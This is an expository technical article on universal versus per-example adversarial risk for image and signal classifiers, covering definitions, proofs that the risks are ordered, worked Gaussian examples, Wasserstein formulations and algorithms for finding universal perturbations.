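# Universal and per-example adversarial risk: definitions, bounds and what adversarial training guarantees

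## The three risks and the attackers they describe

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "keyboard" or "street sign". Researchers have known since 2013 that someone with access to the program can often make it mislabel a picture by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Most work on such attacks lets the attacker design a new change for every picture. The classifier's average loss against this attacker is its per-example adversarial risk. A smaller body of work, which began in 2016, studies an attacker who must add the same change to every picture. The average loss against that attacker is the universal adversarial risk. Images are the standard case, but the same definitions cover sound, radio signals and any other input given to a model as a list of numbers.

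### The classifier, the data and the budget

Most papers use the set-up from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). An input x is a list of d numbers (for a colour picture, the red, green and blue values of each pixel), and y is its correct label. Pairs (x, y) come from a distribution D, which represents everything the classifier will encounter in use, in the same proportions. Researchers have only a finite sample from D, not D itself. The classifier f has adjustable parameters θ, the weights of a neural network, and a loss L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong its output is. The 0–1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. It is zero at p = 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero.

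The attacker adds a perturbation δ, another list of d numbers, to x. The perturbation set S is the set of allowed δ, usually every vector whose norm is at most a budget ε. The two most common norms in the literature are ℓ_∞ and ℓ_2. The ℓ_∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any number in x. The ℓ_2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ_∞ budget therefore models many tiny changes at once, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, while an ℓ_2 budget limits their combined size. For radio signals, ℓ_2 is the natural choice because it represents the power of the perturbation, according to *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (2025).

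A robustness figure means little without its norm and its ε, because budgets of similar relative size can allow different perturbations. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) uses ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 classes, and limits perturbations to either an ℓ_∞ norm of 10 or an ℓ_2 norm of 2,000. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and an average image has an ℓ_∞ norm of about 250 and an ℓ_2 norm of about 50,000, so both budgets are roughly 4% of the image's norm. But changing every value in a 224-by-224 colour picture by 10, which the ℓ_∞ budget allows, gives an ℓ_2 norm of about 3,900, well over the ℓ_2 budget. The ℓ_2 budget, in turn, lets the attacker change about sixty values from 0 to 255, which the ℓ_∞ budget forbids.

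Research on universal and per-example attacks also tends to use different budgets. The most common ℓ_∞ budget for universal perturbations is 10/255 (10 when pixel values run from 0 to 255), according to *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024). Attacks on single ImageNet pictures often need only 2/255, as Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues note in *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018). Figures for universal and per-example risk are comparable only if they use the same S.

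### Three averages

Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) compare three risks in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*. In the formulas below, E is the average over pairs (x, y) from D, and sup is the highest value the attacker can reach or approach.

Expected risk: R_exp(θ) = E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

Per-example adversarial risk: R_adv(θ, S) = E[ sup over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

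Universal adversarial risk: R_uni(θ, S) = sup over δ in S of E[ L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

R_adv and R_uni differ only in the order of averaging and taking the worst case. R_adv is the average over inputs of the worst case for each input, while R_uni is the worst case over δ of the average over all inputs. The attacker can be thought of as choosing a rule that assigns a perturbation to every input. Under R_adv the rule can be any function with values in S, but under R_uni it must be constant. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, call this the only technical difference between the two kinds of attack.

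A toy case shows how much the order can matter. Let D consist of two equally likely inputs, −1 with the label "negative" and +1 with the label "positive". The classifier outputs the sign of its input, and the attacker may shift an input by up to 1.5 in either direction. Without an attack the classifier makes no errors, so R_exp = 0 under the 0–1 loss. The per-example attacker shifts −1 up and +1 down, so the classifier gets both wrong and R_adv = 1. The universal attacker must apply the same shift to both inputs. Any shift that moves one input across zero moves the other further from zero, so the classifier gets at most one wrong and R_uni = 1/2. In general, R_exp ≤ R_uni ≤ R_adv as long as S contains the zero perturbation.

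### What each attacker knows

The per-example attacker sees the input before acting. The attacker runs a new search for each picture, which requires computing time and access to the picture between its arrival and its classification. In the formula, the attacker can also use the correct label y as well as x, because the supremum is inside the average.

Mummadi and colleagues describe a universal attacker who knows the network's architecture and weights, can feed it any input, and can observe the outputs and the gradients of the loss (the directions in which small changes raise it). The attacker also has examples from the same distribution as the future inputs, but not the future inputs themselves. They do all the hard computation beforehand, then only have to add δ to each input. R_uni assumes a slightly stronger attacker, who can evaluate the average over D exactly. An attacker with a finite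 sample may pick a worse δ and cannot exceed R_uni on average over future inputs.

A sticker on a camera lens is the standard physical case. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, printed six small dots on transparent film with an office laser printer and fixed the film over a lens. Each dot appears in the picture as a faint blur that a viewer would probably mistake for dust. The sticker stays the same while the camera moves, so its designer has to choose in advance a single pattern that works across angles and distances. Li and colleagues tried five pairs of object and chosen wrong label (such as keyboard to mouse and street sign to guitar pick), filmed 1,000 frames for each, and ran the frames through ResNet-50, a widely used image network. On average, the network labelled about 27% of frames correctly and gave the chosen wrong label to a little over 52%. The 52%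 is firmer evidence of the sticker's effect, because the network labelled unaltered test photos of keyboards "mouse" 0% of the time. Some of the other errors may come from odd camera angles, and the video results include no sticker-free run for comparison.

The sticker fits the definition of R_uni only approximately. Each translucent dot blends with the picture, changing a pixel value x to (1 − α)x + αγ, where α is the dot's opacity at that point and γ is its colour. Because the size of the change depends on what is behind the dot, Li and colleagues write the attack as a function π(x) instead of a sum x + δ. The formula for universal risk still works with π(x). More seriously for anyone citing the result, they tuned each sticker to a single class, so the average covers only pictures of that class, such as keyboards, rather than everything the camera might see. S is also much smaller than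 a norm ball, since it holds only patterns that a printer and a lens can produce. Without that restriction, one digital pattern made the classifier label 83% of street-sign test images "projector", though the pattern was too opaque to go unnoticed.

Universal risk can matter even without an attacker. Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, studied neural networks that recover messages from noisy radio signals. They point out that the same shift in every received signal could correspond to persistent interference or hardware distortion. For one decoder and code, a universal perturbation with a thousandth of the signal's ℓ_2 norm raised the share of wrongly decoded blocks from one in 50,000 to about one in 640. Random noise of the same size raised it only to about one in 9,800.

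### Where the terms come from

The universal perturbation was defined before the universal risk. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for a single vector v, with a norm below a set limit, that changes the classifier's output on at least a chosen share of images. Across six networks, with an ℓ_∞ limit of 10, they found vectors that changed the predicted label on 78% to 94% of 50,000 validation images. Their definition is a yes-or-no condition with a threshold, and it uses neither a loss nor the correct label.

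Adversarial risk was motivated by a different concern, that in some settings a single catastrophic failure is unacceptable. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) ideally wanted to control the worst loss on any input that D can produce. Brute force can't compute this loss, because the search grows exponentially with the dimension of the input and requires knowing in advance which inputs D can produce. They therefore took the worst loss within a distance ε of each example and averaged the results. Mądry and colleagues had defined essentially the same average a year earlier, as a population risk that includes an adversary. Uesato and colleagues restricted the search to nearby points that D could produce, while Mummadi and colleagues later allowed any x + δ with δ in S, even if D could not produce it.

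Uesato and colleagues also warned that the measured risk is a lower bound on the true risk, because an actual attack may not find the worst perturbation. The gap can be large. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a defence called PixelDefend kept 75% accuracy in its original evaluation but less than 10% under a stronger attack. Measured values of R_uni are lower bounds for the same reason.

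Mummadi and colleagues presented their three risks as an extension of Uesato's definitions, and revised the paper in 2019. Their notation differs from that of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who write ξ for the budget and δ for the tolerated share of failures. Mummadi and colleagues write ξ for the perturbation and δ for a target error rate.

### Loss, error rate and fooling rate

Papers on universal attacks report several different numbers, often under similar names.

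| Measure | What it averages for a given δ | Value at δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | L(θ, x + δ, y) | R_exp for that loss |
| Error rate | 1 if f(x + δ) ≠ y, otherwise 0 | the ordinary error rate |
| Fooling rate | 1 if f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Targeted success rate | 1 if f(x + δ) = t, the attacker's chosen label, otherwise 0 | how often the output is t anyway |

Average loss and error rate can rank two perturbations in opposite orders. Suppose each is applied to the same 100 images. The first raises the cross-entropy on one image to 200 and leaves the other 99 correctly classified with a loss of 0.01, so the average loss is about 2 and the error rate is 1%. The second lowers the right label's probability to 0.2 on 60 images, all of which are then misclassified, and leaves the other 40 correct with a loss of 0.1. Its average loss is only about 1, but its error rate is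 60%. Shafahi and colleagues cap the loss because one image can in principle push the average to infinity, and Mummadi and colleagues do the same. Average loss does limit the error rate. When an image is misclassified, the right label has probability at most one half, so the loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. The error rate therefore can't exceed the average cross-entropy divided by 0.69, though a high average loss doesn't guarantee a high error rate. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) distinguishes adversarial classification risk, which counts errors, from adversarial surrogate risk, which uses a loss suited to training.

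Fooling rate is the most widely adopted measure of a universal attack, according to *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021). It counts how often the predicted label changes, whether or not that label was correct. If the classifier was right on the clean image, a changed label is an error and the two measures agree. They can differ on images that the classifier already got wrong. A wrong label that stays the same counts as an error but not as fooled, and a wrong label that changes to the right one counts as fooled but not as an error. Error rate and fooling rate therefore differ by at most the clean error rate. For a classifier with 22% clean error, a fooling rate of 80% is compatible with any error rate from 58% to 100%. The extremes are unlikely, but the fooling rate still can't be used in place of R_uni under the 0–1 loss.

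Targeted success rates depend on which inputs are counted. Park and colleagues average over all inputs, so pictures that already belong to the target class count as successes, and with ten equally common classes a perturbation that does nothing scores about 10%. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) leaves those pictures out. Success is even more ambiguous for models that generate text. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) found that universal attacks on models that answer questions about images changed 66.4% of the answers, while only 0.756% contained any of the content the attacker wanted.

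A definition of adversarial risk must also specify what the classifier's output is compared with. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) distinguish three tests of a successful attack: the output differs from the old output, from the true label of the original input, or from the true label of the perturbed input. They recommend the last because it alone guarantees an actual mistake. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that this test is usually impossible to apply in practice, because nobody has labelled the perturbed inputs. The three risks above use the original label y. The choice hardly matters for an accurate classifier and small perturbations, but universal perturbations are not always small. In one illustration by Mummadi and colleagues, the perturbation needed to defeat a hardened model hides a cat so completely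 that a person could not identify it either, yet the formula still counts the model's output as an error.

### The training goal

Mądry and colleagues turn the per-example risk into a goal for training, with the attacker's maximum inside the trainer's minimum:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack on one example, and the outer minimum is the search for weights that keep the loss low despite that attack. Shafahi and colleagues write the universal counterpart by moving the maximum outside the average and replacing D with the training set. The attacker then looks for one δ for the whole training set, rather than a new one for every picture as in the formula above.

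## Proving the order of the risks and measuring the gaps

The ordering R_exp ≤ R_uni ≤ R_adv follows from the definitions and holds for any model and any data. The sizes of the gaps depend on both. In the worked example below, the per-example attacker raises the error rate about five times as much as a universal attacker with the same budget.

### The proof

Let g(δ) be the average loss when the attacker adds δ to every input:

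g(δ) = E[ L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

R_exp is g(0), and R_uni is the supremum of g(δ) over S. If S contains the zero perturbation, this supremum is at least g(0), so R_exp ≤ R_uni.

The inequality can fail when S leaves out zero. In the earlier toy case with inputs at −1 and +1, a classifier that outputs "positive" only above 1.5 gets the second input wrong, so R_exp = 1/2 under the 0–1 loss. If the attacker's only permitted move is to add 1 to every input, the inputs become 0 and 2, the classifier gets both right, and R_uni = 0. If S also included zero, the attacker would leave the inputs unchanged, and R_uni would be 1/2.

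For the second inequality, let M(x, y) be the supremum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ in S, so that R_adv = E[M(x, y)]. For any fixed δ₀ in S, the loss under δ₀ is at most M(x, y) on every pair (x, y), because δ₀ is one of the per-example attacker's options. Averaging both sides over D gives g(δ₀) ≤ R_adv. Since this is true of every δ₀ in S, the supremum of g over S is also at most R_adv, so R_uni ≤ R_adv. This step works for any S, such as a norm ball or a set of printable stickers, even if S doesn't contain zero.

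Mummadi and colleagues argue the second inequality by contradiction. They suppose that R_adv is smaller than R_uni and take a perturbation ξ that attains R_uni. The per-example attacker could use ξ on every input, so R_adv would be at least as large as R_uni, which contradicts the assumption. This argument assumes that some ξ attains the supremum. Under the 0–1 loss, perturbations may approach the supremum without any of them attaining it, so the direct proof is slightly more general.

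The same reasoning gives the exact gap between the two risks. For a given δ, R_adv − g(δ) is the average of M(x, y) − L(θ, x + δ, y), the amount by which the loss under δ falls short of the worst-case loss for each example. R_adv − R_uni is the smallest average shortfall achievable with a single perturbation applied to all examples.

The definitions do not limit this gap. If there are n equally likely inputs and each is misclassified only under its own perturbation, then R_uni = 1/n and R_adv = 1. The gap is limited if the loss is never negative and some list of N perturbations in S includes a worst one for every example. The largest of N non-negative losses is at most their sum, so R_adv ≤ N × R_uni.

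### Two normal distributions and one cut-off

Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x is drawn from a normal distribution with mean y and variance 1. The classifier outputs the sign of x, and the attacker may shift x by up to 0.5 in either direction. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Without an attack, the classifier gets a +1 input wrong when x falls below zero, which is one standard deviation below the mean of x for that class. This happens with probability Φ(−1), or 15.9%. By symmetry, the −1 inputs have the same error rate, so R_exp = 15.9%.

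Now add the same δ to every input. The error rates become:

- label +1: Φ(−1 − δ)
- label −1: Φ(−1 + δ)

With δ = 0.5, the error rates are 6.7% for the +1 class and 30.9% for the −1 class, and their average is 18.8%. The shift changes every answer for x between −0.5 and 0 from "negative" to "positive". About 15.0% of the −1 inputs lie in that range and become errors, while about 9.2% of the +1 inputs lie there and stop being errors. More −1 inputs are affected because the range is closer to the mean of their class. The average error rate rises by half the difference, 2.9 percentage points.

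A shift of 0.5 also gives the highest average error within the budget. The slope of g at δ is half of φ(1 − δ) − φ(1 + δ), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. For positive δ, 1 − δ is nearer to zero than 1 + δ, so the slope is positive and the average error rises up to the edge of the budget. A shift of −0.5 gives the same average error, with the two classes' error rates swapped, so R_uni = 18.8%.

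The per-example attacker shifts +1 inputs down and −1 inputs up. Both classes then have the error rate Φ(−0.5), so R_adv = 30.9%. Other budgets give these figures:

| Budget ε | R_exp | R_uni | R_adv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.0% | 18.4% |
| 0.5 | 15.9% | 18.8% | 30.9% |
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 26.1% | 50.0% |
| 1.5 | 15.9% | 34.9% | 69.1% |

At small budgets, the universal attack raises the risk very little. R_uni exceeds R_exp by only about 0.12ε², while R_adv exceeds it by about 0.24ε. Shifting every input by δ has the same effect as moving the classifier's cut-off by δ in the opposite direction. Since zero is already the best cut-off, a small move either way raises the risk only slightly.

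Something similar happens with any differentiable loss. For a small ℓ_2 budget ε, R_uni exceeds R_exp by about ε times the length of the average gradient, while R_adv exceeds R_exp by about ε times the average length of the gradients. Gradients that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, but their lengths do not. A measurement at a tiny budget can therefore make a model look nearly immune to universal attacks even though it is vulnerable at a larger budget.

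No other classifier would have a per-example risk below 30.9% on this problem with the same budget. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, prove that for two equally likely normal distributions with the same variance, a cut-off halfway between the means gives the lowest possible per-example risk, as long as the budget is less than half the distance between the means. For larger budgets the lowest possible risk is 50%, and a classifier that ignores its input achieves it.

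The sign classifier is also the best possible against the universal attacker when the budget is 0.5. Suppose the attacker tosses a fair coin to choose between shifts of +0.5 and −0.5. By symmetry, the sign of x is still the best classifier against this random shift, with an error rate of 18.8%. Any other classifier's error, averaged over the two shifts, is at least as high, so its error is 18.8% or more under at least one of them.

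At a budget of 1.5, minimising R_adv selects the wrong classifier for defending against a universal attacker. A constant classifier has the lowest R_adv, but it is wrong half the time under any attack. The sign classifier has a much higher R_adv of 69.1%, but its R_uni is only 34.9%.

### One shift per class

In this example, the per-example attacker can choose each shift from the label alone. It moves every +1 input down by the full 0.5 and every −1 input up by the same amount, so two fixed shifts, one for each label, are enough to reach the per-example risk.

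This is true of every two-class linear classifier, in any number of dimensions. Such a classifier computes a score θᵀx + b, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and outputs its sign. Its margin is y(θᵀx + b), which is positive when the answer is right. Adding δ changes the margin by yθᵀδ, and x does not appear in this expression. Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, give the lowest margin under an ℓ_p budget of ε:

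y(θᵀx + b) − ε‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

For an ℓ_2 budget, ‖θ‖_q is the Euclidean length of the weights. For an ℓ_∞ budget, it is the sum of their absolute values. The worst ℓ_∞ perturbation changes every input value by ε, in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight for label +1 and in the same direction for label −1. The formula gives the exact worst loss whenever the loss falls as the margin rises, as the 0–1 loss and the usual training losses do.

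Two perturbations are therefore enough, and the earlier bound gives R_adv ≤ 2 × R_uni for every two-class linear classifier with a non-negative loss of this kind. In the worked example, 30.9% is indeed below 37.5%. If a two-class model has a much larger ratio, its behaviour on the data is not close to linear. (Measured gaps for neural channel decoders appear later, with the other results on signals.)

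With a curved or broken decision boundary, one shift per class can do far less damage than the per-example attack. Suppose both classes have mean zero, but one has a standard deviation of 1 and the other of 3. Pydi and Jog show that the best classifier for such data has two cut-offs, with the wide class outside them and the narrow class between them. Let the cut-offs be −2 and 2 and the budget be 0.5. A wide-class input at 2.2 must move left to cause an error, while one at −2.2 must move right, so no single shift works for the whole class. The error rates are 27.0% without an attack, 28.1% under the worst universal shift, 28.4% with one shift per class and 36.4% under the per-example attack. Nearly all the extra damage here comes from letting the attacker see x, since seeing the label adds only 0.3 percentage points.

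The risk with one shift per class and the heap risk, where small groups of examples share a perturbation, always lie between R_uni and R_adv. Both are the basis of training methods discussed later.

### When two of the risks are equal

If S contains zero, R_exp = R_uni exactly when no δ in S raises the average loss above its unperturbed value. This happens if the classifier makes the same prediction for every input, or if the perturbation budget is too small to change any prediction. In both cases, R_adv also equals R_exp.

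A model with R_exp = R_uni can still be vulnerable to per-example attacks. For example, if the four pairs (x, y) with x = ±0.3 and y = ±1 are equally likely, the sign classifier is wrong half the time, so R_exp = 1/2. Any common shift of up to 0.5 creates as many errors as it removes, so R_uni is also 1/2. A per-example attacker can choose a different shift for each pair and make all four answers wrong, so R_adv = 1.

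R_uni = R_adv when a single perturbation in S is a worst choice for almost every example (all but a set of probability zero). The converse holds if the risks are finite and some δ attains R_uni. Equality then means that the average shortfall of this δ, the worst-case loss on an example minus the loss under δ, is zero. Since the shortfall is never negative, it must be zero for almost every example. If no δ attains R_uni, equality means that S contains perturbations whose average shortfall is arbitrarily close to zero.

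Under the 0–1 loss, if some common perturbation δ attains R_uni, the gap is the share of examples that are misclassified under some other perturbation but not under δ. In the two-Gaussian example, this share is 12.1%. With δ = +0.5, these examples all have the label +1 and lie between −0.5 and 0.5, where a downward shift would make the classifier wrong.

Evaluating one class at a time removes the conflict between classes. On the +1 inputs alone, the universal attacker in the example can shift every input down and reach 30.9%, the same as the per-example attacker. For the same reason, the success rates of the single-class camera stickers may be much higher than the universal risk over a mixture of classes.

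### Attacks as movements of the data

The universal attacker adds the same δ to every input, which shifts the whole distribution D by δ without changing its shape. R_uni is the highest expected risk over all these shifted distributions. The per-example attacker can also stretch, squeeze or split the distribution, as long as no input moves further than ε.

The ∞-Wasserstein distance measures this kind of change. Picture two distributions P and Q as two arrangements of the same amount of sand. A transport plan, or coupling, specifies how much sand goes from each place in P to each place in Q. Every plan has a longest trip, ignoring trips that carry no sand in total. The distance is the shortest possible longest trip:

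W_∞(P, Q) = inf over plans of the longest trip ‖x − x′‖

The 1-Wasserstein distance, by contrast, uses the average length of the trips.

If S is the set of all perturbations with norm at most ε, the per-example risk has an equivalent form:

R_adv(θ, S) = sup over D′ of E[ L(θ, x, y) ], with (x, y) drawn from D′

D′ must have the same proportion of each label as D, and for each class, its input distribution must lie within W_∞ distance ε of D's. *Adversarial flows* and several other papers impose the label rule by assigning infinite transport cost to changing an example's label. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, interpret this rule as forbidding attacks on the class distribution.

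A per-example attack moves each input by at most ε, so the resulting distribution is one of the allowed D′. Conversely, every allowed D′ comes with a plan that moves each input by at most ε, so the loss at each new position is at most M(x, y). The technical part of the proof is showing that such a plan exists and that the attacker's choices across all inputs define a valid probability distribution.

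Different papers prove the equality under different conditions. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) proves it for inputs in d-dimensional space when the loss is Lebesgue measurable in x, a condition weak enough to cover ordinary neural networks. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) proves it for any Borel measurable function, a slightly narrower class. *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) assumes a continuous loss, a continuous model and bounded data. These assumptions yield an explicit rule that sends each example to a worst point within its budget.

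Translating the data by δ is a transport plan that moves every point a distance of ‖δ‖, so every universal attack within the budget produces one of the allowed distributions D′. This gives a second proof that R_uni ≤ R_adv. The distributional form requires the allowed perturbations to form a norm ball. If they are a set of printable stickers instead, this inequality still holds, but the W_∞ ball includes changes that no sticker can make.

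The two attackers also differ in what they lose by revealing their plans. In the two-Gaussian example, if a universal attacker announces a shift of +0.5, the defender moves the cut-off to 0.5 and the error rate returns to 15.9%. A per-example attacker can announce that it will move the class means from −1 and +1 to −0.5 and +0.5, and no cut-off gets the error rate below 30.9%, because the classes now overlap more. Pydi and Jog (2022) prove that, for two classes, the 0–1 loss and inputs in d-dimensional space, the per-example contest has an equilibrium, so neither side gains from moving second. A universal attacker restricted to one fixed shift has no such guarantee, and benefits from choosing the shift after the defender has fixed the classifier.

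### Other Wasserstein distances

Distributionally robust optimisation aims to find models that do well on every distribution near the observed one. A survey of the field, *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), identifies the W_∞ equality as the field's link with adversarial training. But much of the field uses the 1- or 2-Wasserstein distance, and a guarantee for a ball in either of those distances protects against a stronger attacker.

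*Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) shows how the p-Wasserstein attack differs from the per-example attack for linear regression with squared error. For finite p ≥ 2, the p-Wasserstein attacker can give each training example its own budget, as long as a combined total stays within a limit. At p = ∞, every example has the same budget, so the two attacks are the same.

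Sharing a budget across inputs can greatly increase the risk. In the earlier example, with inputs at −1 and +1, the sign classifier and a budget of 0.5, no input can reach zero, so R_adv = 0. An attacker who only has to keep the average movement within 0.5 can move just under half of each class across zero, for an error rate of almost 50%. The p-Wasserstein risk is at least as large as R_adv, which is at least as large as R_uni, so an upper bound on the p-Wasserstein risk is also an upper bound on R_uni, though it may be very loose.

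The hard limit of the W_∞ ball also means that a tiny change in the data can sharply change the lowest possible risk. Kim and Kwon place three equally likely classes at the points (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and let the attacker move each by up to 1, measured as the sum of the absolute changes to the two coordinates. All three can just reach (0, 0), where no classifier can tell them apart, so the lowest possible risk is 2/3. If the third point starts even slightly further out, it can no longer meet the other two, and the lowest risk drops to 1/3. For their statistical results, Kim and Kwon replace the hard limit with a cost function that rises smoothly with distance.

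### Is the per-example risk always defined?

A quantity has an average over D only if it is measurable, which roughly means that D assigns a probability to each range of its values. M(x, y) is a supremum over infinitely many perturbations, and it may not be measurable even when the original loss is. Pydi and Jog show that for every positive ε there is a Borel set, the standard kind of set to which probability theory assigns probabilities, whose expansion by ε is not Borel. If a classifier outputs one label exactly on that set, the usual theory doesn't define the probability of drawing an input that an attacker can push into it.

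One way to repair the definition is to enlarge the collection of sets that have probabilities. In d-dimensional space, the Lebesgue measurable sets are enough, because expanding one of them by a closed ball gives another. Frank and Niles-Weed use the universally measurable sets, which also keep the supremum measurable. A simpler repair uses the closed expansion, which includes every point whose distance to the set, defined as an infimum, is at most ε, even if no point of the set is that close. This expansion always has a probability, but it can let the attacker slightly exceed the budget. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) sets the problem aside and gives only an informal argument for the distributional form.

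Pydi and Jog consider the omission harmless for applied work but blame it for incorrect proofs in some theoretical papers. For a network with a continuous loss and a closed norm ball, M(x, y) is continuous, so the difficulty does not arise. It also does not arise for R_uni, because each g(δ) is the average of a measurable loss and the supremum is taken over these averages.

### Risks under random perturbations

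Some papers report an "adversarial risk" that involves no worst case over S. *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, 2021) defines two such risks for two-class problems under the 0–1 loss. PAC-Bayes theory bounds the error of a weighted vote among many classifiers, and it suits averages better than maxima. Both risks use perturbations drawn for each example from a noise distribution over S, and that distribution may depend on x and y.

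- The averaged adversarial risk, R_avg, is the probability that the classifier is wrong after one random perturbation.
- The averaged-max adversarial risk, A_n, is the probability that it is wrong for at least one of n independent perturbations.

Viallard and colleagues prove that R_avg ≤ A_n ≤ R_adv and that A_n cannot fall as n grows. They do not compare these risks with R_uni, but the definitions show how R_avg relates to it. If the noise distribution is the same for every example, R_avg is an average of g(δ) over random δ, so it cannot exceed the supremum, R_uni. If the noise depends on the example, it may concentrate on each example's worst perturbation, and R_avg can then be as high as R_adv. With either kind of noise, R_avg can be lower than R_exp, because random perturbations can also correct errors.

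A_n can exceed R_uni even when the noise doesn't depend on the example. The maximum is inside the average, as it is for R_adv, so each example gets the worst of its own draws. In the two-Gaussian example, let the noise be +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. With one draw, A_1 is 18.8%, which equals R_uni. Two draws include an example's harmful shift with probability 3/4, which raises A_2 to 24.8%. A_5 is 30.1%, close to the per-example risk of 30.9%.

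An upper bound on R_avg therefore does not by itself limit R_uni or R_adv. Viallard and colleagues partly address this with the bound R_adv ≤ R_avg + TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of randomly perturbed and worst-case examples. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. In the two-Gaussian example, TV is about 19.1%, so the bound on R_adv is 37.9%, against a true value of 30.9%. However, computing TV requires knowing the worst-case perturbations, which usually cannot be found for a neural network.

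Random draws can still give a lower bound on universal risk if the evaluator applies each draw to all the examples, averages the loss for each draw, and then takes the highest average. Taking the maximum for each example before averaging gives an estimate of A_n, which may be well above R_uni.

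## Searching for a universal perturbation

Nobody can compute R_uni exactly for a neural network, because the average loss g(δ) can have many separate peaks in S. Evaluators instead search for a δ that makes g(δ) high. The value they find is a lower bound on R_uni, apart from sampling error, so a weak search can make a model look safer than it is.

Shafahi and colleagues ran four searches on one CIFAR-10 network with the same 5,000 images, ℓ_∞ budget of 8 and step size. The network's accuracy without an attack was 95.2%. Plain gradient ascent reduced it to 42.56%, while PGD, gradient ascent with momentum and the Adam optimiser all reduced it to between 13% and 14%. An evaluator who had tried only plain gradient ascent would have reported an error rate of 57% instead of 87%. The cause may be a badly chosen step size, since Shafahi and colleagues note that PGD and Adam, which normalise the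 gradient, are less sensitive to it.

### Adding up attacks on single images

The original search by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues builds one perturbation out of many per-example attacks:

1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Take the next image x from a sample. If f(x + δ) already differs from f(x), skip it.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change r, in ℓ_2 norm, that gives x + δ + r a different label from x.
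4. Replace δ with δ + r and project it back into S. For an ℓ_∞ budget, this means cutting every value back to between −ε and ε. For an ℓ_2 budget, it means shrinking the vector to length ε.
5. After a full pass through the sample, stop if the fooling rate on it exceeds a chosen target. If not, make another pass.

Step 3 uses DeepFool, a per-example attack that treats the decision boundary as flat near the current point, moves the point to that boundary, and repeats until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the search on 10,000 ImageNet images, ten per class. Shuffling the images changes the result, and five shufflings gave five nearly perpendicular perturbations for the same network, so a network can have many different universal perturbations.

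This procedure's weakness is that each step uses only one image. In the earlier toy case, with inputs at −1 and +1, the sign classifier and a budget of 1.5, changing the first input's label takes a shift of just over +1. That shift puts the second input at about 2, so the procedure adds about −2 and δ becomes about −1. The second input is now misclassified, but the first returns to its original label. The next pass reverses both changes, and δ oscillates forever if the target is above one half. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, describe the same oscillation in practice and attribute poor final results to it. Shafahi and colleagues also point out that the procedure is not guaranteed to converge.

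### Gradient steps on the average loss

Stochastic PGD works on the average loss directly. It starts from a random δ in S, draws a mini-batch of m examples, and applies this update:

δ_(k+1) = Π_S[ δ_k + α_k · sign( (1/m) Σ ∇_δ L_adv(θ, x_i + δ_k, y_i) ) ]

Here ∇_δ is the gradient with respect to the perturbation, α_k is the step size, and Π_S is the projection back into S. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so every coordinate of δ moves by α_k. The search then draws a new mini-batch and repeats.

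The attacker tries to raise L_adv, which can differ from the loss that the evaluator reports. The 0–1 loss is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient can't guide the search. Mummadi and colleagues therefore allow a smooth substitute in the search even when the risk counts errors. Several papers on universal attacks set y_i to the label that the network predicts for the clean image, which suits a fooling rate. To estimate R_uni, the search should use the correct label.

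Shafahi and colleagues compared the two procedures on the same 5,000 training examples, running each for ten passes. The table gives accuracy on validation images. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and its simple images allow a much larger budget.

| Network and data | ℓ_∞ budget | No attack | DeepFool-based search | Stochastic PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1, ImageNet | 10 | 69.7% | 40.7% | 19.8% |
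| VGG16, ImageNet | 10 | 70.9% | 36.0% | 22.5% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 95.2% | 20.0% | 13.9% |
| LeNet, MNIST | 76.5 | 99.3% | 24.9% | 5.7% |

On InceptionV1, PGD took 482 seconds and the DeepFool-based search took 9,856. At equal effort, the DeepFool-based search understated the error rate in every case, though more passes might have helped it.

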